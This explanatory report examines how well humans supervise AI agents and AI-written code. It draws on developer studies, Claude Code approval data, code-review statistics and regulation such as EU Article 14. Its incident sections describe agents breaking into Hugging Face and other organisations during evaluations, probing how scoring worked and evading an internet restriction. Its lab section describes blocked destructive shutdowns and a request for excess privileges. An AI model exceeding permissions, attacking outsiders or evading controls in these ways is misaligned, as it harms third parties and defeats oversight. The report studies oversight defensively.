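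Studies of people who supervise coding agents come closer to these conditions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers, who used two shortcuts to save effort. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and they assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The first shortcut makes commission errors more likely and the second omission errors, since a test suite doesn't flag a fault that nobody wrote a test for. Both shortcuts are understandable when an agent produces more code than anyone can read. The research describes how developers work but doesn't provide a detection rate that the hospital could use for d.

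### What improves detection?

Designers often respond to poor supervision by adding explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well humans and AI performed together. They suggest that researchers give these features less attention. Results varied enormously between experiments, so some explanations may help in some settings, but the hospital shouldn't assume that adding one will raise d.

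Explanations can backfire. Some of Kaur's participants trusted the tools because they were popular or produced attractive charts, and used the charts to rationalise strange results. Participants with GAM charts read them more accurately and with less mental effort than those with SHAP charts, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. Despite this scepticism, they were not significantly less willing to deploy the model.

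Explanations that people ask for may work differently from explanations that appear automatically. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers who questioned the assistant about its code did well on the quiz. Thinking of questions may have helped them, or they may have been more curious to begin with. An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by requiring some randomly chosen reviewers to question an agent before approving its work.

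*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues expect AI researchers to respond similarly if they know an auditor may ask them to explain their work, but this prediction is based on a much older kind of automation.

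More checking by a hospital's safety officer helps only if she can see more than a model's new validation score. If the hospital blames her for bad releases but not for needless delays, she also has a reason to reject anything unfamiliar.

Rewards could balance these pressures. Yuen reports that Li and Fan (2026) reduced bias by giving people an incentive to evaluate and correct an algorithm's predictions, without making the decisions less accurate. That is promising, but lower bias at the same accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that people caught more errors. An incentive would also be harder to design for a pipeline, because the hospital may not know for months which corrections were right, and paying for each correction would reward needless ones.

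The order in which a reviewer sees information may also matter. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The officer could therefore review a sample of recent patients and write down when each alert should come before she opens the system's recommendation. This takes longer than reading a score and clicking "approve", but it could expose the problem with version 7 because she could compare the times she wanted with the model's alert times.

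## What has supervision caught and missed in working organisations?

A company that supervises real agents doesn't know how many faults there are to find, as researchers do when they plant them. It has to judge its supervision from logs of what people checked and from the mistakes that came to light. Several such records appeared in 2026, and most show people checking a smaller share of the work as agents produce more of it. They show much less clearly how many extra errors get through.

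### How developers supervise coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The interviews cover what the developers did before and during a run, as well as their habit, described earlier, of trusting an agent's plan and its passing tests.

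Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. Some set firm limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many then worked out a plan with the agent and split the job into pieces small enough to test separately. One learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the project.

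Few users watched the agent work. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so they stopped it, rewrote the request and started again. The researchers suspect that constant watching was unnecessary because the tasks were small. If so, the same habits may be riskier with agents that work alone for hours.

Developers did most of their checking at the end, and found it hard because they hadn't written the code. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. Whenever an agent fixed a problem, developers felt they had to review everything again in case the fix had changed something else. They reviewed more strictly when the stakes were higher. One developer read every line of code that colleagues relied on, while another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations.

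Developers relied on plans and tests, but they also skimmed the output for anything odd and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". A company would record that as a complete review. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if both agents learned the same mistake.

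Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were keen users. The study is good evidence of how such people supervise agents, but it didn't measure how many faults they missed.

### What people approve and when they interrupt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people used it. According to Blockchain News, the study found that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports both trends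 without the percentages.

Experienced users seem to monitor and override the agent instead of approving each action. That could be a sensible use of their attention, but there are other explanations. Someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse it beforehand. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up after ten. Anthropic points out, in a text reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the shift may come from users changing the default settings to suit their preference for more independence as they learn what the agent can do. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

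In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace most permission prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. To explain the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 per cent of the commands were harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. Users do object to some kinds of request, since they rejected 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as unsafe in most situations.

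Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked the same command in 937 cases (89 per cent). Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fewer prompts would therefore help, but testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

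The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic sells the product that did better and does not report a false-alarm rate for the experiment. Still, the gap is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

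### What happened when output doubled

The most detailed independent evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it is added. The company supplied records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

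Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate links AI use to an increase of about 46 per cent, with the rest coming from company-wide changes. Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so AI's exact share of the rise is uncertain.

The company's total volume grew faster still, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because more people were submitting code. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

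The table converts these percentages into quantities, which are easier to interpret. It starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and applies the reported shares to the larger volume.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The company still used human review, and reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before. But the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

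Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored received about 9 per cent more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to a decision. This suggests that when people did review AI's work, they looked at it at least as closely as other work. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through human review, which was slow. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first edit to completion, compared with about 73 hours in 2026.

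The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-authored change, the same developer was no more likely to open a bug fix than expected from how busy they were. However, reversals per developer rose about 1.4 times while pull requests of all kinds rose about 1.8 times. This fits the volume argument, which predicts a lower error rate but more errors in total. The support is only rough, since developers also reverse changes for reasons other than faults.

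A reversal also requires someone to notice the problem. If people read less of the code, they may notice fewer faults, so a steady reversal rate could hide a decline in quality. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss undetected defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also placed no limit on its AI spending and had many new projects, so conditions there were unusually favourable for doubling output.

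### Do fewer comments mean worse review?

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar strain in public AI projects. They examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations and compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, at least 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI authorship. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace.

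The study's main measure is the number of human comments per 1,000 lines of changed code, counting only merged pull requests that a person reviewed. By June 2026 it had fallen by more than half for code both with and without traces of AI. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the study's monthly totals. The table excludes accounts that submit unusually large volumes.

| | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
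|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Much of the fall in comments per line comes from larger pull requests. Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, while the average pull request more than doubled in size where the researchers detected AI and grew by 65 per cent where they didn't. A reviewer who writes one comment on 700 lines may have skimmed them. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would read closely in any year. Comments per line fell by a similar amount in the 332 repositories that were active throughout, so new projects don't explain the change.

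The difference in review rates between code with and without traces of AI is less certain, because it disappears when the researchers give more weight to repositories with more regular contributors.

High-volume accounts received much less attention. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, and call them fleet operators because such volumes suggest automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but only 20 per cent in June 2026. In repositories active throughout, the June figure was 44 per cent, so part of the fall comes from a change in which projects the data cover. Comments fell from about 1.8 per 1,000 lines to about 0.8 in June. The researchers selected the accounts by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote the code, so the figures show how people treat bulk submissions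 in general, not AI submissions in particular.

Comments also don't show everything reviewers pay attention to. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. A reviewer who once asked the author why a function existed might now get the answer from an AI assistant and leave no comment. Automated reviewers may also deal with spelling and formatting before a person looks. In these cases, fewer human comments would mean less routine work, with no loss of understanding.

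However, Bodkin and colleagues cite research by McIntosh and colleagues in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. *Level Up!* found no support for the idea that using AI removes the difficulties caused by volume, although it might help reviewers keep up. The paper's interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they are already overloaded.

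Reviewed changes can get plenty of attention on average while many other changes get no review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most open-source pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although one would expect core members to need less checking.

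A fall in review comments is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that review got worse. In a better test, experienced engineers would re-examine a random sample of approved changes from before and after the fall, without knowing the date or the author, and count the faults that the original reviewers missed.

### What the laboratories disclose

Anthropic runs auto mode by default for all its own use of Claude Code, so the classifier checks actions before they take effect. Anthropic describes three actions the classifier blocked. In one case, Claude tried to shut down about 2,000 running units of software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, Claude tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the third, Claude asked for full administrative control for a task that required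 only permission to read billing records.

These three catches are valuable, but they were chosen as examples, so they don't give a detection rate. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and the share the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns against applying that figure to real use.

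The companies disclose less about how much of the models' output people read. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, posting under a pseudonym, said staff had little choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read the first one's output. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, placed Anthropic at a stage where people manage development only by exception. These remarks may not describe how their colleagues work, but all three people know the work well and have little reason to understate how much they check.

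OpenAI and Anthropic both publish how often people step in to help their agents. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these counts do not distinguish a researcher who understood the code and spotted a flaw from one who only saw that the result was wrong and asked for another attempt. A fall in interventions could therefore mean better agents or less attentive people. Neither company has proposed a level of intervention at which it would slow down. The three researchers want independent auditors to question staff about their work, which gives them a reason to stress the limits of these figures, but anyone can check their claims against what the companies publish.

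### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them.

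METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

Investigators needed AI to analyse the record because it was so large. At 30 seconds for each message or file, one person would need about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days, to go through them all, without stopping to work out how they fitted together. The logs were useful afterwards, but nobody could have read them fast enough to stop the attack, and a person could not have approved each action of 1,200 agents. Supervision on that scale depends on limits that hold without anyone watching and on alarms that reach someone with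 the authority to stop the run.

The evaluation was a form of supervision, meant to find out what the agents could do. A hospital would take a similar risk if it tested a new model on its live alert system, because a mistake in the test setup could harm the patients it was meant to protect.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Both measures limited further risk but came after the harm to Hugging Face.

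On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It later halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

### Pauses and a cancelled release

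In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access. It then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this wider pause to the September run, but the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

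The clearest case of supervision working before release came later that month. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Testing revealed a fault, someone had the authority to act on it, and the company accepted the delay. This account relies on press reports, so outsiders can't tell how serious the fault was or how close the company came to releasing the model anyway.

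The case also shows two limits of a release gate. A model that often exceeds its permissions will probably do so during testing, but one that does so once in 100,000 tasks may not. A release gate also protects the public from a released model, whereas Bodkin and colleagues note that the summer's best-known incidents involved unreleased models. Those models were already running inside the companies, where only internal controls could stop them.

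### Errors that nobody caught

All these records leave out the errors that nobody noticed. Pull requests were reversed because somebody found a fault, sessions were flagged because a safety system picked them out, and the Hugging Face attack became public because the victim disclosed it. A company with poor detection could therefore report fewer incidents than a careful one.

Two separate checks of the same work can give a rough estimate of how much both missed. Anthropic's experiment is a useful trial of this method because the true number of dangerous commands is known. Auto mode caught 937, the testers caught 143, and 137 of these were the same. If the testers were equally good at catching the commands that auto mode missed, the total number would be about

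143 × 937 / 137 ≈ 978.

The true total was 1,053. The two checks together caught 943, so 110 commands got past both, whereas the method gives an estimate of 35. The estimate is too low because the commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to spot. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of those it let through.

A hospital could use the same method by having two people review a sample of releases without seeing each other's conclusions. If they tend to overlook the same faults, the estimate of missed faults will be too low, so the hospital should treat it as a minimum. Planting a few known faults in the sample would show how far off the estimate is.

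## Which rules and practices are meant to make supervision effective?

A hospital that plants faults to test its reviewers does so voluntarily. The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, requires that people be able to oversee certain systems effectively, but its article on human oversight does not specify what share of faults they must catch or how to measure it. Researchers have proposed more specific checks, mostly for companies that use AI to build AI.

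### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it belongs to a product that certain EU safety laws cover, or if people use it in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The provider, which develops the system, has to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which the overseers must be able to:

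- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

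Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer. Most of Article 14's list corresponds to two of them, epistemic access and causal power. The list does less to support the other two, self-control and fitting intentions. The hospital's safety officer may know about automation bias and still approve her fortieth request of the week too quickly. Article 14 also doesn't address whether her employer rewards her for delaying a bad release.

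These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. If the hospital's model were part of a medical device under those product laws, the later date would apply.

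The duties are lighter for deployers, the organisations that use a system. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note that a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it when serious risks appear. In their reading, the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to implement the provider's oversight measures. For example, a provider could build an excellent review screen, but the hospital could leave its officer too little time to use it.

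### Why the pipeline is harder to cover

Article 14 covers systems "during the period in which they are in use". The European Commission says the Act exempts research, development and prototyping before release. Article 14 would therefore not have required anyone to supervise the agent while it added the blood-gas feature to version 7 of the hospital's model.

The Act still affects development indirectly, because providers of high-risk systems must check whether their data are suitable and free of harmful biases. In the original text of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a silent trial on live patient data might fall under the Act before the system is released.

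Agents fit the scheme badly. The European Commission says that the rules for AI systems apply to agents too, but an agent isn't automatically high-risk, so Article 14 could cover the ward's model but not the agent that built it. Even where it covers an agent, Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the required controls would work. An automatic shutdown helps only if somebody has foreseen what should trigger it, and reversing an action requires a safe earlier state, which can't be restored once an agent has sent patient records outside the building.

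It is also unclear whether the Act covers AI companies that use their own unreleased models to build the next ones. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) works through the arguments on both sides. The Act applies to providers that put a system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. But it exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo proposes reading the Act as covering internal use unless this exemption applies, but not work done before internal use begins. Much would then depend on whether improving a commercial model counts as scientific research.

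Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models go further by requiring providers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Under the accompanying code of practice, the ability to automate AI research counts as a source of such risk. Gardhouse and colleagues find little in the code about how to supervise agents in practice.

California's Senate Bill 53, as Pistillo quotes it, explicitly requires large developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using those models internally. The law covers work that may fall outside the EU Act, but it would not cover a hospital's faulty alert model, because the hospital is not a large frontier developer and the harm would not be catastrophic.

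In their guidance on model risk, US banking regulators expect banks to document their models, record problems that arise in use and fix them. But Bodkin and colleagues report that the 2026 revision excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would presumably still cover an ordinary credit-scoring model that an agent had built, but it would not cover the agent.

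### Can a human overseer make a flawed system look safe?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can legitimise flawed ones. If people can't do the checking a rule requires, the public gets little protection, while the agency can answer critics by pointing to the overseer. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

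His argument depends on how the organisation responds to having an overseer. In the earlier example, a reviewer who couldn't see the evidence reduced the expected loss from a release only slightly, from $2,000 to $1,960. If the hospital were reassured by her signature and used the model on twice as many wards, the expected loss would rise to $3,920. A reviewer who caught half of the bad releases would do net harm only if the hospital more than doubled its use of the model because of her. These figures leave out any benefit to patients on the extra wards.

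Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, agree that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight, but they propose a different remedy. They conclude that developers and employers should give overseers better conditions, because agents act in too many different situations for anyone to test them all beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues add that nobody has shown that AI review can adequately replace human understanding.

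These answers are persuasive only if the better conditions raise detection rates, and Green wants evidence of this in advance. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, which gives regulators some room to ask for that evidence.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to test whether people understand the AI research they are responsible for. Staff lose this understanding when they accept more work than they can read, and the audits address that problem.

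Each audit covers one contribution, which is a unit of work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs, such as a new data set or a completed experiment. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it. Auditors pick some contributions at random and others because they are important, novel or show signs of hasty review. Random audits find common failures more reliably than rare ones. When 25 per cent of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. When only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Both numbers assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 60 per cent, the company would need 29 audits instead of 17. Random audits would also miss most failures. If 50 of a company's 200 contributions in a quarter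 would fail, 17 random audits would include about four of the 50. The audits therefore test the organisation, which would still need other checks on individual releases.

The auditors study the code, experiments and records before they notify the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, which might last up to 90 minutes. The team must explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. At least one team member must be able to answer for each important aspect of the contribution, and the team must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work.

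The audit requires three levels of understanding.

| Level | What it covers | In an audit of version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves and how the team made decisions | Why the model uses the blood-gas feature, and what happens if the laboratory feed fails |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results | Where the higher score came from, and any odd results |
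| Limited | The inner workings and root causes of the model's behaviour | No need to explain these beyond what the field itself understands |

The third level answers an obvious objection, which is that nobody can fully explain a large neural network.

One critical gap is enough to fail the audit. The contributors then stop developing the work, and the company pauses every release that depends on it, including internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. Less serious gaps lead to a conditional pass with a deadline. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its permission to release anything, and the company rolls back affected releases. A team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. Managers may not punish individuals for a failure, a rule meant to prevent scapegoating.

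For a pilot of 22 audits, Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (roughly 45 per audit) and 150 hours of staff time (roughly seven per audit). The estimate excludes the auditors' initial training and the work of giving them access. A frontier company could easily afford such a pilot, but finding enough qualified auditors would be harder.

The audit could become a formality if teams crammed for it or if auditors feared losing a client. Short notice, unscripted follow-up questions and an outside review board should reduce these risks. Another weakness is that the grading doesn't count a mistake of scientific judgement as a failure of understanding. The hospital's team might pass because it knows exactly how the blood-gas feature raised the score, even though it wrongly believes that the alerts still come early enough.

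Nobody has yet tried the procedure on real teams. The proposed pilot would not block any releases. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that finding no gaps could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audit was too weak. A company could help distinguish the two by including a few contributions that staff had deliberately accepted without reading.

### Measuring whether oversight keeps up

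Chan and colleagues propose metrics that would track oversight across a whole company. Three of them bear directly on what supervisors do.

Under one proposal, people who use AI in a company's high-stakes decisions, such as approving a large training run, dividing up computing power or deploying a model, would record what the AI contributed and how they supervised it. The AI might have supplied the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. These records could show that authority was moving to AI without anyone having decided that it should. A company could add the questions to its existing approval forms, so most of the extra work would be deciding which decisions to cover and protecting sensitive plans. But people may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and staff who complete the form for every approval can start giving the same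 answers without thinking.

A company could track researchers' time with software that sorts what they do on their screens into categories such as writing code and reviewing AI output. It could then see whether the hours that automation saves go towards oversight. The company would have to build the software and persuade staff to accept the intrusion. The figures would miss mental effort and anything people work out away from their desks. They might also count an hour with an agent's log open as review when the researcher hadn't read it.

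In **retrospectives on escaped defects**, staff would take a random sample of AI-generated work and record who reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects later appeared, when they appeared, and how serious they were. This addresses the lack of feedback that makes it hard for reviewers to learn. Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort of the three, since someone has to define what counts as a defect and track which parts AI produced.

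The results could be misleading because staff would probably send the riskier changes to reviewers. If 8 of 400 reviewed changes turned out to be defective, compared with 6 of 600 unreviewed ones, review would appear to double the defect rate from 1 to 2 per cent. The company could instead compare changes of similar risk or choose some at random for extra review. Neither method would count defects that nobody found.

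All three are still largely proposals. OpenAI's figures on the working weeks its researchers spend on safety are a coarse version of the second, but the tracking systems that Chan and colleagues describe mostly have not been built. Bodkin and colleagues also object that none of the metrics includes a point at which a company should stop. A company could choose a threshold in advance, such as pausing a team's releases if serious escaped defects double. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, as the pass mark in an audit is.

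### Interfaces and routines for reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues (August 2026) focus on the attention and skill of the person who approves an agent's work. They also warn that if developers treat each approval as a sign of success and train the agent on it, approvals from tired reviewers could teach the agent to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make the next review worse. They present this as a plausible risk and give no measurements of how often it happens.

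Their remedies are partly features of the software and partly rules for the workplace. At the hospital, they might work as follows.

| Proposal | Cause of failure | Cost | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Anchoring on the agent's answer | Slower decisions | She writes the same vague sentence each time |
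| She answers a question before a risky approval, such as what evidence would change her mind | Approving out of habit | Interruptions that users may dislike | An AI assistant writes her answer |
| The agent presents a finished unit of work for review as a whole | Too many prompts, and faults that arise from several steps together | Longer reviews | She skims a large batch |
| The hospital plants known errors, called canaries | A decline in attention that nobody notices | Preparing realistic errors and keeping them off the wards | Staff learn what planted errors look like |
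| Analysts regularly build models without AI | Loss of skill | Less output | Managers cancel the sessions in busy weeks |
| Staff take breaks, change tasks and share long shifts | Fatigue | More staff and more handovers | The next reviewer accepts the last one's notes |
| Someone who doesn't benefit from a release reviews it, and the hospital rewards careful checking | Poor incentives | Slower releases | The reviewer still reports to the manager with the deadline |

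Canaries would be especially useful where real faults are rare. The safety officer might encounter a harmful release only once every two years, but planted faults could test her every month. If she normally caught half of them, she would miss four in a row only about 6 per cent of the time, so four straight misses would be a good reason to offer her a break or retraining. The release system would have to block the planted version even if she approved it.

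Other proposals call for tracking how long reviewers take, how often they disagree with the agent and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use against staff, and that people may change their behavior just to score well. For example, an officer whose manager expects six minutes per review could leave the window open that long without reading the case.

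The paper combines ideas from earlier research with some new ones, but it doesn't test the full set on people who supervise agents. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used something very like a canary to measure attention, but it didn't show that canaries improve attention.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents without help, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that supervising an agent is different because users have to authorise actions while a long plan is still unfolding, rather than judge a set of search results. This is a reasonable reply, but experienced users of Claude Code do seem to have adapted how they supervise it.

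### AI-assisted review

AI can review every change, so it addresses the problem of volume more directly than any routine for human reviewers. AI review is also the most widely used of these practices, and it already covers most proposed changes at the company that doubled its code output.

Bodkin and colleagues support using AI to assist human reviewers, for instance by writing critiques that help a person find faults, but they reject using it to replace reviewers until someone shows that this is safe. The start-up Recursive and, in a separate project, Lu and colleagues aim to automate AI research fully, without people inspecting the work, though both acknowledge that making this safe is an unsolved problem. Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier company used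 it in production.

Assisted review uses computing power, and people spend time on false alarms. It becomes a formality when the human reviewer reads only the AI's summary and agrees with it. The company's records then show two approvals, although only the AI has examined the change.

Chan and colleagues suggest testing automated oversight with a method they call oversight red-teaming. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate results inside a sealed copy of its working environment, then count how often its safeguards caught the attempt. Building a realistic copy takes considerable work. The test would measure how well the safeguards detect instructed sabotage, but not how likely an AI system is to attempt it unprompted.

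### Embedded outside evaluators

Staff may hesitate to stop a release that their colleagues and managers want. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to bringing in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. This addresses conflicts of interest inside the company and the public's dependence on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic also wants governments to make the practice mandatory.

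Evaluators with such access could carry out comprehension audits, because they could read the code and meet the people responsible for it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company's commitment includes testing what staff understand. A framework by Brundage and colleagues comes closer, because at the top three of its four assurance levels, auditors would stay for months and interview staff about how processes work in practice.

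Outside audits require a company to share confidential work and spend time training evaluators, who need nearly as much expertise as its own researchers. Few people have that expertise, and only a handful of companies need it, so evaluators who lose one company's cooperation may have few others to work with. Evaluators who rely on a company for fees or continued access have a reason to report problems gently. The strongest safeguard Bodkin and colleagues propose is to make outside audits compulsory and prevent companies from choosing their own auditors.

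Outsiders have investigated particular failures, as METR did after the attack on Hugging Face. The September commitments are meant to put evaluators inside the company while the work is going on, but Bodkin and colleagues, who wrote soon afterwards, had no results to report from them. Access alone would not let an evaluator stop anything. If the hospital invited an outside clinician to observe version 7's silent trial, it would have to decide beforehand whether she could postpone the release or only write a report.
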